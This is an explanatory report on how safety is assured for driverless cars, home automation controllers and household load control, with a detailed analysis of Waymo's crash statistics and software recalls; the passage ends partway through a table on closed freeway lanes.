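# Safety assurance for driverless cars, automated homes and household energy control

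## What are these systems, and how far do they already act together?

Driverless cars, home controllers and load controllers all make everyday decisions automatically, without a person approving each one. A driverless car carries passengers through traffic with nobody at the wheel. A home controller is the hub, app or cloud service that operates the devices in a house, such as the lights, heating and alarm. A load controller is a company that carries out load control, which means switching or adjusting household appliances remotely to change how much electricity they draw. The three come from different industries and have different regulators, but they share roads, electricity, mobile networks and cloud services, and one household can depend on all three in a single evening.

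### Driverless cars

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a car's driving within set conditions, with no person in the car ready to take over. *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, contains much of the vocabulary for these systems, but its definition is slightly wider and also covers cars in which a person must stand ready to take over. Cameras and other sensors supply data to software that detects and classifies what is around the car, plans manoeuvres, steers, brakes and signals. The passenger chooses the destination, which is not part of the driving task. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

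A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which it is approved to drive. A regulator can narrow that domain. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from driverless freeway trips after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued its service on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo had already filed a federal recall report in June over the same kind of incident. In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to the US road safety regulator and fixes it with a software update, so nobody has to bring the car to a garage.

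When a car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Before that, it may use remote assistance, in which remote staff respond to its requests or suggest a path while the car still drives itself. California distinguishes these staff from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time. California also requires the company to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

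### Home controllers

A home controller responds to the time of day, sensor readings, spoken commands and the location of a phone or car. It usually follows trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". IAA Mobility's *A good connection*, an undated overview from a motor show's website, describes a typical chain of these rules. When the driver taps a screen on the way out, the lights go off, the garage door closes and the robot vacuum starts. The alarm switches on once the vacuum has finished. The household chooses the rules, which run on a platform supplied by a company such as Amazon, Google or Bosch.

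Fixed rules can be replaced by a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses commands and sends them to tools or devices, so nobody has to specify in advance which command follows which event. Some controllers manage only energy, setting the consumption of several appliances together and taking account of tariffs and any rooftop solar panels.

### Load controllers

Britain plans to license load controllers. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) defines a load controller as a legal entity that creates a load control signal, or changes one in order to alter its effect on an appliance. The signal is a digital message that makes the appliance adjust the electricity flowing into or out of it, immediately or later. According to Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation*, the planned regime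 covers home car chargers, electric heating, home batteries and the batteries of private electric cars.

The department sorts the messages that reach an appliance by how much they leave open:

- An instruction fixes a schedule, for example no charging until midnight and a start at one o'clock.
- A constraint sets a limit, such as no more than 5 kW between 5 pm and 7 pm, and the appliance plans its own running below it.
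- An incentive is information, typically a tariff, from which the appliance works out a schedule for itself.

Only instructions and constraints count as load control. A company that only sends out prices needs no licence, even if many appliances respond to those prices in the same way. The distinction is harder to apply when an appliance's "own" planning happens in its manufacturer's cloud, because the manufacturer is then sending it instructions. The department intends to exempt the manufacturer anyway, provided the purpose is to benefit the consumer and not to sell services to the grid or to electricity traders.

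If Parliament agrees, licence applications should open in March 2027 and the duty to hold a licence begin in March 2028. The government wants to increase the total household and business demand that can move away from peak hours, which it calls consumer-led flexibility, from 2.5 GW in 2023 to between 10 and 12 GW by 2030. The *Smart Secure Electricity Systems Programme* response on governance restates this goal.

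### One household, one evening

The household described below is invented. Its taxi runs under Californian rules and its electricity under British ones. The British rules for its charger are already in force, but those for its load controller are still to come.

At twenty to six a robotaxi brings one of the residents home. She chose the destination in the operator's app, and the automated driving system decided the rest from its own sensor data. Near the house a delivery van blocks the street, so the car sends a request to remote assistance, and a person there suggests a way round. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad, and adds that the system can reject the advice. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in a quarter of a second, and the remote worker then needs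 time to look at the scene, so the car has to handle emergency braking itself. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and it may no longer need the answer if the van moves off, as Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains. One company runs the car's software, the app and the remote assistance.

The family's own electric car is plugged in but not charging, because the cheap rate starts at midnight. The charger's software made that decision using the electricity supplier's tariff data and the time the owner wants the car ready. According to the UK government's guidance *Regulations: electric vehicle smart charge points* (2022), a charger must be sold with preset off-peak hours, which the owner can accept, change or remove. It must also allow for a randomised delay, so that neighbouring chargers don't all start at once, and must keep charging if it loses its network connection. The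 supplier has provided only an incentive. If a company had instead ordered the charger to wait until midnight, that company would have made the decision and would need a licence to do so.

At six the load controller turns down the heat pump. It chooses from a range of possible schedules reported by the heat pump, using signals from the grid or the electricity market and the preferences the family gave when it signed up. The family's contract is with a flexibility service provider, the British term for the firm that deals with the customer. The provider may be the load controller or another company, so the firm named on the bill may not be the one that sent the instruction. The heat pump follows the instruction within its safety limits unless a person uses an override, which stops or reverses an automated decision with immediate effect.

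At eleven, if every phone is at home, the home controller locks the doors, closes the garage and switches on the alarm. Someone in the family set this rule, and the controller's maker runs the service that checks the time and the phones. The service detected the resident's return through her phone, as the taxi sent the house no information about it.

Each of these decisions is reasonable, but nobody has compared them. Suppose the night rule also lowers the thermostat, and the load controller schedules the heat pump for the cheap hours after midnight. The two companies have no agreement about which command takes priority.

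### Three meanings of "without human oversight"

People use this phrase for at least three situations. Nobody may approve each action, nobody may be watching, or nobody may be able to intervene. They come apart in practice:

| System | Approval of each action | Watching | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | None | Varies by company | Possible, with a delay |
| Home controller | None; the household approves a rule once | Only the household, if it looks | Possible by hand, or by app while the service works |
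| Load controller | None; the household consents by contract | Usually only the household, if it notices the change | Possible by override |

Waymo promised on a 2024 version of its rider help page that it monitors all of its active cars, but in February 2026 it wrote that remote assistance does not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Both statements can be true if the company tracks whether a car has stopped but does not watch it drive. Its staffing suggests this, with about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Other companies work differently. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that remote staff at the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide can drive the cars, and that Tesla's staff in Austin monitor the fleet and step in when a vehicle gets stuck, though by its own account the details are opaque.

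In at least one timed case, a police officer had to move a Waymo car during a shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, in contact with the company, to disengage the automated driving system and drive to a nearby garage. California has added a way to intervene with a whole fleet at once. Emergency officials can order an area cleared, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to a summary of the rules in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. People can therefore intervene with these cars, but a minute or two is far too long to prevent a collision, even if it is enough to clear a street. Preventing a collision depends entirely on the software.

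Household systems give people more time to step in than driverless cars do, since a cold room or an unlocked door seldom does harm within seconds. A resident at home can turn a key or flip a switch, but someone who is away depends on the app and the company's service that supports it.

### How far coordination has gone

Working links between two of these systems are common. Links between car and home go back to at least 2015, when, according to IAA Mobility, Tesla Model S owners could control their heating and lights through the car's browser. Mercedes and Bosch later let drivers open the garage door by voice, and Renault and a start-up called Otodo showed a system that prepares the house when the car approaches. These links carry commands and locations between private cars and houses, but they play no part in driving the car.

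Between home and grid, tariff-driven charging is ordinary. New private chargers in Britain have had to support it since June 2022.

Cars can also feed electricity back. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, runs a programme in which a parked car can power the house during an outage or supply the grid when demand is high. Lambert (2026), in *PG&E expands V2X program with Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and $17K incentives*, reports that the utility added models from Kia, Volvo, Polestar and Nissan in September 2026. Subsidies can reach about $17,000, but that total includes a bonus reserved for the first 250 people to enrol, which gives some idea of the planned scale. Fleets that sit idle for long hours, such as school buses, are well suited to this. California's school buses now supply enough power for about a thousand homes, according to Dow (2026), in *How electric school buses power 1,000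 homes in California*.

Robotaxis have few idle hours, and their best-documented link with the grid is through used batteries removed from the cars. Infobae's *Waymo no quiere contaminar* (2026) reports that Waymo sends these batteries to B2U Storage Solutions, which builds them into storage cabinets in California and Texas that charge when solar and wind power are plentiful and discharge at the evening peak. 24 Канал's *Старі батареї Waymo отримають нове життя* (2026) reports that B2U's 24-megawatt-hour site near San Antonio could support the grid that Waymo's cars there use for charging.

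Much larger figures also circulate, but they are estimates of potential. *Just 10% of California's EVs could provide 9 GW of grid power* (Lewis, 2026) reports 9 GW for 12 hours, or 108 gigawatt-hours. At 90 kilowatt-hours per car, the size of the battery in Waymo's Jaguars, that would take 1.2 million full batteries, completely drained. If those cars are a tenth of the total, California would need 12 million electric cars, far more than it has today.

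None of these schemes puts driving, the home and electricity demand under one coordinator. The Californian programme comes closest, because a single charger connects car, house and grid, but the car serves only as a parked battery, and the programme does not involve its driving software or the house's locks. A pilot elsewhere may go further. IAA Mobility expects car and home to "increasingly merge together", and the British government is writing a common specification for messages between load controllers and appliances. This would give many companies one format for energy messages, but it would not create a single network, and it does not cover taxis or door locks.

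The main thing these systems share is what they depend on. They respond to the same prices and fail in the same power cuts, though no one arranged this.

### One device and many

This dependence changes what it takes to show that a system is safe. Suppose each of 1,000 chargers fails independently on 1% of evenings (the numbers are invented). On a typical evening about ten are out, and there are almost never more than 25 out at once. If they all also depend on one cloud service that fails on one evening in 1,000 and stops every charger, each charger's failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, which a test of one charger would hardly detect. But about once in three years, all 1,000 stop together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a fault, a service or a condition. Robotaxi fleets have already stopped in this way in San Francisco and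 Wuhan. Chargers that are working correctly can also overload a local network if they all start at the same cheap hour.

Regulators have begun to treat groups of these systems as needing their own assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules on automated driving require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs's index of vehicle regulations. In *Large load controllers Tier 1 Cyber Assessment Framework and associated guidance*, the British government has consulted on separate security requirements for the biggest load controllers.

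Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to reason about such combinations. Each contract states what a component will do if specified conditions around it hold. A charger might guarantee a full battery by seven in the morning, assuming the mains supply holds. A robotaxi company might guarantee to clear a street within two minutes, assuming the mobile network is up. Each guarantee can be sound by itself, but if the mobile masts run on the same mains supply as the charger, one power cut can void both guarantees.

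## How is a driverless car shown to be safe enough?

Road deaths are so rare per mile that no company can show by test-driving alone, before release, that its cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do. Companies instead build a safety case that combines evidence from analysis of what might go wrong, simulation, trials on closed tracks and a gradual release to the public. Crash statistics come later, once the cars are carrying passengers, and provide a check on the earlier judgement that the cars were safe enough.

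### Evidence before release

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. Engineers list hazardous events, such as a loss of braking on the approach to a junction. They rate each event for how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D bringing the strictest rules for design and testing. When brake assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can press harder on the pedal, but a robotaxi has no driver and so needs a backup that takes over automatically.

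A car with no broken parts can still misjudge what is in front of it. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* describes Volvo's 2017 trials in Australia, where software that had learned to recognise deer and elk could not interpret how kangaroos move. ISO 21448 covers such hazards as "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers search for conditions that lead a working system to make a dangerous decision, such as low sun, a redesigned road sign or an unfamiliar animal. They can fix the problems they know about or exclude the conditions that cause them. They also have to look for conditions nobody has thought of, but they cannot prove that they have found them all. Simon Burton, the Bosch engineer who wrote the York article, recommends that developers narrow the operational design domain until they can argue convincingly that the car is safe everywhere inside it.

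Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an outside body test finished driving software without needing to know how it works. Part of their scheme resembles a driving licence exam, with set tasks such as following a car or reacting when another one cuts in. To justify testing ordinary driving, they point to a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

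The rest of the scheme estimates a crash rate by simulating realistic traffic in which dangerous situations come up far more often than on real roads, then correcting for the difference. If a situation x has probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulator, each crash in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 real encounters and one of ten simulated ones. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth. This method, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased rate from far fewer simulated miles, provided that the model of traffic is right. It can't correct for hazards missing from the model, such as kangaroos in a simulator built from Swedish driving data.

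Track tests check what a simulator can get wrong, such as how hard the brakes grip or how well a sensor works in spray. They are slow and expensive, so they cover few situations. Outsiders see little of either kind of testing. Liu and colleagues write that no systematic third-party programme exists yet and that the companies' own protocols are largely inaccessible. Companies do publish some results. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a driver. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

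The cars are then tested on public roads. In a new city, Waymo starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then runs the cars without one for employees only, then for riders invited from a waiting list, and finally for anyone with the app. According to Waymo's blog, the invited stage in Houston lasted from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders. A new vehicle also starts with a specialist aboard, as Hyundai's Ioniq 5 did in July. Each step exposes more people to any problems the earlier steps missed, so safety depends a lot on whether the company has decided beforehand which results would make it stop.

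### One branch of a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of automated vehicles. It sets out what a safety case has to address and how to assess it, but contains no pass mark in crashes per mile. The developer divides a broad claim, that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain, into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. One such branch might look like this (the numbers are invented):

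- Claim: at 25 mph on a dry street, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 13 metres ahead.
- Argument: the car travels 3.4 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to detect the person and start braking, and another 8.9 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. That makes 12.3 metres. The claim holds if the car reacts that fast, brakes that hard and can still do both after any single fault.
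- Evidence: for the reaction time, recorded sensor data and simulations with children, dark clothing and low sun, from the work under ISO 21448. For the braking, track tests. For the faults, trials under ISO 26262 in which engineers disable one brake circuit or one computer.

Writing out the branch shows which conditions it depends on. On a wet street, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 19 metres to stop, so the claim fails. The developer can make the car slow to about 20 mph in the rain, exclude rain from the operational design domain, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The case of a pedestrian stepping out eight metres ahead needs another branch, probably about driving more slowly past parked cars. UL 4600 requires the developer to keep checking such conditions once the car is in service, for instance by logging its reaction time whenever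 somebody steps out.

The method's weakness is that it can omit a hazard entirely, even if every branch on paper is sound, and a reviewer can easily miss the omission. Waymo says it evaluates every new software release before deployment, yet its cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

### How many miles would prove it?

If fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, n must be large enough that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so n ≈ 3.0/r.

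*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that its rate is no higher than 1.2, a fleet needs to drive about 250 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release.

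Waymo has now passed that distance, but only by operating a commercial service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Comparison with the earlier total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) suggests that it added about 92 million miles in half a year in the four areas it counted at the end of 2025. At that pace, driving 250 million miles takes about 16 months.

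The formula applies only to a record with no fatal crashes, so the total mileage alone does not settle the question. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to 525 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, because the usual normal approximation is inaccurate for such small numbers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to judge them. Measuring the fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

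Injuries are common enough that a car's injury rate can be judged much sooner. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate. This is why the published comparisons deal mainly with injuries.

A major software change weakens these inferences because r may no longer be the same. A fleet might drive 200 million miles without a fatal crash, receive a new release, and then drive another 20 million miles without one. If the release left the risk unchanged, all 220 million miles count and the upper limit is about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If the old miles are irrelevant, the limit is 15, more than ten times the human rate. Evidence about which case is closer to the truth has to come from the other layers, such as rerunning old situations with the new software, rather than from the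 mileage.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, one contributor agrees with the researcher Phil Koopman that assuming no change is normally wrong. The contributor still finds the calculation useful because it gives the most that a mileage record could support under ideal conditions, which exposes inflated claims. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because, it says, splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and recent miles dominate the total anyway. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it cannot show that next month's release is safe. Waymo leaves that question to its safety case.

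### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo claims its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The main independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The table gives crashes per million miles.

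| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo | Humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
| Waymo, same miles | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (about 77–85%) |
| Waymo, same miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
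| Teoh and colleagues, same miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on graphs. The approximate intervals here are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain a police report in time, and with so few crashes, one or two missing cases would matter.

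Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi that collides with another car counts as one vehicle in Waymo's own record. Counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that last correction, the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows a reduction of 82%.

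Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem differently. Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US regulator, so the researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car driving without anyone at the wheel. Classifying crashes this way takes judgement, but the injury result doesn't depend on fine distinctions. It was unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes. If all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72% below the human one.

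The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for under-reporting explains the whole gap. In San Francisco it explains only a small part. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS benchmark covers a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Weighting by dense streets is fairer in principle, but it makes Waymo's result sensitive to the company's own adjustment. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes in the city is only 35% below the human rate, which Streetsblog (2026), a news site on street safety, suggests may reflect uneven police reporting.

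The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from its benchmark. It counts 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than humans did, though this estimate is based on two crashes. Waymo cars were also struck from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

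Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, while the IIHS rate is 1.19 times the human one. The IIHS ratio is based on only three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of it lists reductions of 92% in injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% with cyclists and 96% at intersections.

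Robotaxis also carry fewer people who could be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all American operators, Jang (2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo answers that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags inflate even when the car is empty. The airbag result makes it hard to attribute most of the benefit to empty seats.

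All these analyses rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and found that its classifications reflected the companies' point of view. Data on where each car was hit show that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Insurance claims offer a partial check because the other party files them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo and relying on its mileage data, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Against recent car models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

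No comparable crash rate can be calculated for the other American companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Amazon's Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the study. Its crash rate would equal the human rate if it had driven 2.5 million miles, but would be a tenth of that rate if it had driven 25 million. Tesla says its cars are safer than human drivers, but the US regulator opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports. Baidu's service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities falls outside the American reporting system, so neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang could include it.

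One company's safety record does not necessarily apply to another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped driverless service, had a higher crash rate than Waymo in the same city. Raw counts also cannot substitute for rates. The regulator's records contain 537 relevant incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Over the same year, crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled, but the newspaper's analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per mile fell.

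### What a good average leaves open

A low crash rate shows that the cars crashed less often than the average human driver over the miles and in the places they have driven so far. The rate can stay low even if the cars make the same mistake every time they meet a particular situation. Suppose Waymo's fleet had driven into closed roads 1,000 times over its 271 million miles, and one entry in 500 had injured someone. Those two extra injuries would raise Waymo's rate only from 0.67 to 0.68. Because every car runs much the same software, the mistake would recur until the company corrected it, and it could do more harm if the next closed road had workers on it.

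Crash counts miss some real failures. Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, and the company says the recent freeway incidents in California involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure is not evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways, from which California has barred them. Quartz (2026) reports similar caution from analysts, who note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

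Other harms don't involve a crash. For example, a robotaxi that blocks a street may delay an ambulance. The comparison also omits some collisions, because Waymo includes only crashes in which its car hits something or is hit, to match the way police record vehicles. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped robotaxi, that crash isn't counted.

Using the average driver as a yardstick is open to dispute, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Streetsblog called the human bar "way too low" in a headline, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe". The new UN regulations set the standard at a competent human driver, which is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo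 compares its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it has no crash rate for such drivers on real roads.

Total harm also depends on how much driving there is. At Waymo's own injury crash rates, its cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. However, a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds some risk, because it doesn't reduce human driving.

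### The cost of waiting

Developers reply that critics compare their cars with perfection when the real alternative is human driving. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, makes the same complaint. Waymo also cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

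Waymo's figures imply about 310 fewer injury crashes for every 100 million miles its cars drive in place of people. At the service's current scale, pausing all of it for half a year would mean roughly that many more injury crashes. Both estimates assume that the benchmark is right and that the riders would otherwise have gone by car.

The RAND argument depends on knowing that the cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers. Waymo has good evidence of this for injuries on city streets, and a general ban there would probably lead to more injuries than it prevented. Its case for freeways is much weaker, because it has no published comparison for them and its surface-street service can continue while it corrects the fault. A company that publishes no mileage cannot show that delaying its cars would cause any additional deaths.

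## How do we know that a software fix has worked across a fleet?

Every car in a fleet can make the same mistake even if the fleet's crash rate is low. The usual remedy is a software update. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within days, so it knows exactly which ones have the new software. But an installed update may not fix the mistake. Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after updates that had reached every affected car. Checking whether a fix has worked requires counting how often the cars still make the mistake and how often they had the chance to.

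### From incident to update

The school-bus fault came from a software update. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the bus stops signalling. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, so a car that had correctly stopped or slowed drove on past the bus, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a required filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

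Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They changed the software so that waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule.

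Before such a release, engineers run regression tests, which repeat situations the software used to handle well, to check that the change hasn't caused new errors. For this patch, the tests would need to include school buses, which the car should now wait for, as well as fire engines and city buses, which it should still make room for. Waymo reports that validation succeeded but does not describe the tests.

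A regression test catches only what somebody thought to check. If the test ends once the car has stopped for a bus, software that drives off two seconds later will pass. Replaying recorded encounters is also limited, because once the new software moves the car differently from the recording, the simulator has to estimate how other road users would have reacted.

Waymo then sent the hotfix to its cars in stages, between 5 and 17 November. A staged release limits the damage from a bad update but often misses rare faults. If a fault would appear once a week across the whole fleet, it would appear about once in 20 weeks in a twentieth of the fleet, so a two-week trial on those cars would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known bus incident followed about a week later. Slower stages give more time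 to notice a new fault but leave the old one in the remaining cars for longer.

Some repairs take much longer than the hotfix did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped on an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, then moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

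A recall can be filed after the cars have already been fixed. Waymo filed the school-bus recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December 2025, but the last car had received the hotfix by 17 November. Any comparison of incidents before and after the fix therefore has to use 17 November as the dividing line.

### The buses after the fix

Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district said the violations continued after Waymo's updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cases may involve cars that didn't yet have the hotfix, but every car had it by 1 December.

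A patch can remove the fault it was written for without ending the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car and kept it waiting for an answer, so the fault that Waymo repaired in November may have played no part. A regression test of the driving software alone would miss this failure if it assumed that remote staff always answer correctly.

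On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

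NHTSA's finding that most of the violations it counted came after the fix shows that they continued, but they may still have become rarer. The faulty release had been in most of the fleet for only about two months when Waymo finished the update, while the earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Suppose that 80% of the cars' encounters with stopped school buses came after the fix. If the fix had done nothing, about 80% of the violations would also have come after it. If 60% of the violations came after it, the risk per encounter fell to (60/80) ÷ (40/20) = 0.375 of its earlier level, a reduction of about 62%. If 95% did, the risk rose almost fivefold, yet both percentages count as "most". *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, notes that NHTSA has not made its total public. Even the total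 would be hard to interpret without the number of encounters before and after the fix.

Waymo's reply has similar gaps. The eight months without a citation since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Violations also lead to citations only if someone notices them and writes them up, and the first known case in September 2025 led to none. The Austin bus in the January case had cameras that film cars passing its stop arms. Where most buses have these cameras, eight months without a citation is reasonably good evidence of improvement, but it is weaker evidence elsewhere.

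Waymo's choice of March as a starting point suggests that citations continued for some months after the hotfix. NHTSA and Waymo could therefore both be right. The November 2025 remedy may have been inadequate, and later changes to the software or remote assistance may have solved most of the problem by spring. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, which matters more for preventing another than whether the original recall succeeded.

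### Closed freeway lanes

The closed-lane case went through more rounds. The April and May figures below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from Waymo's later filing, 26E086, which Rivers (2026) summarises in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
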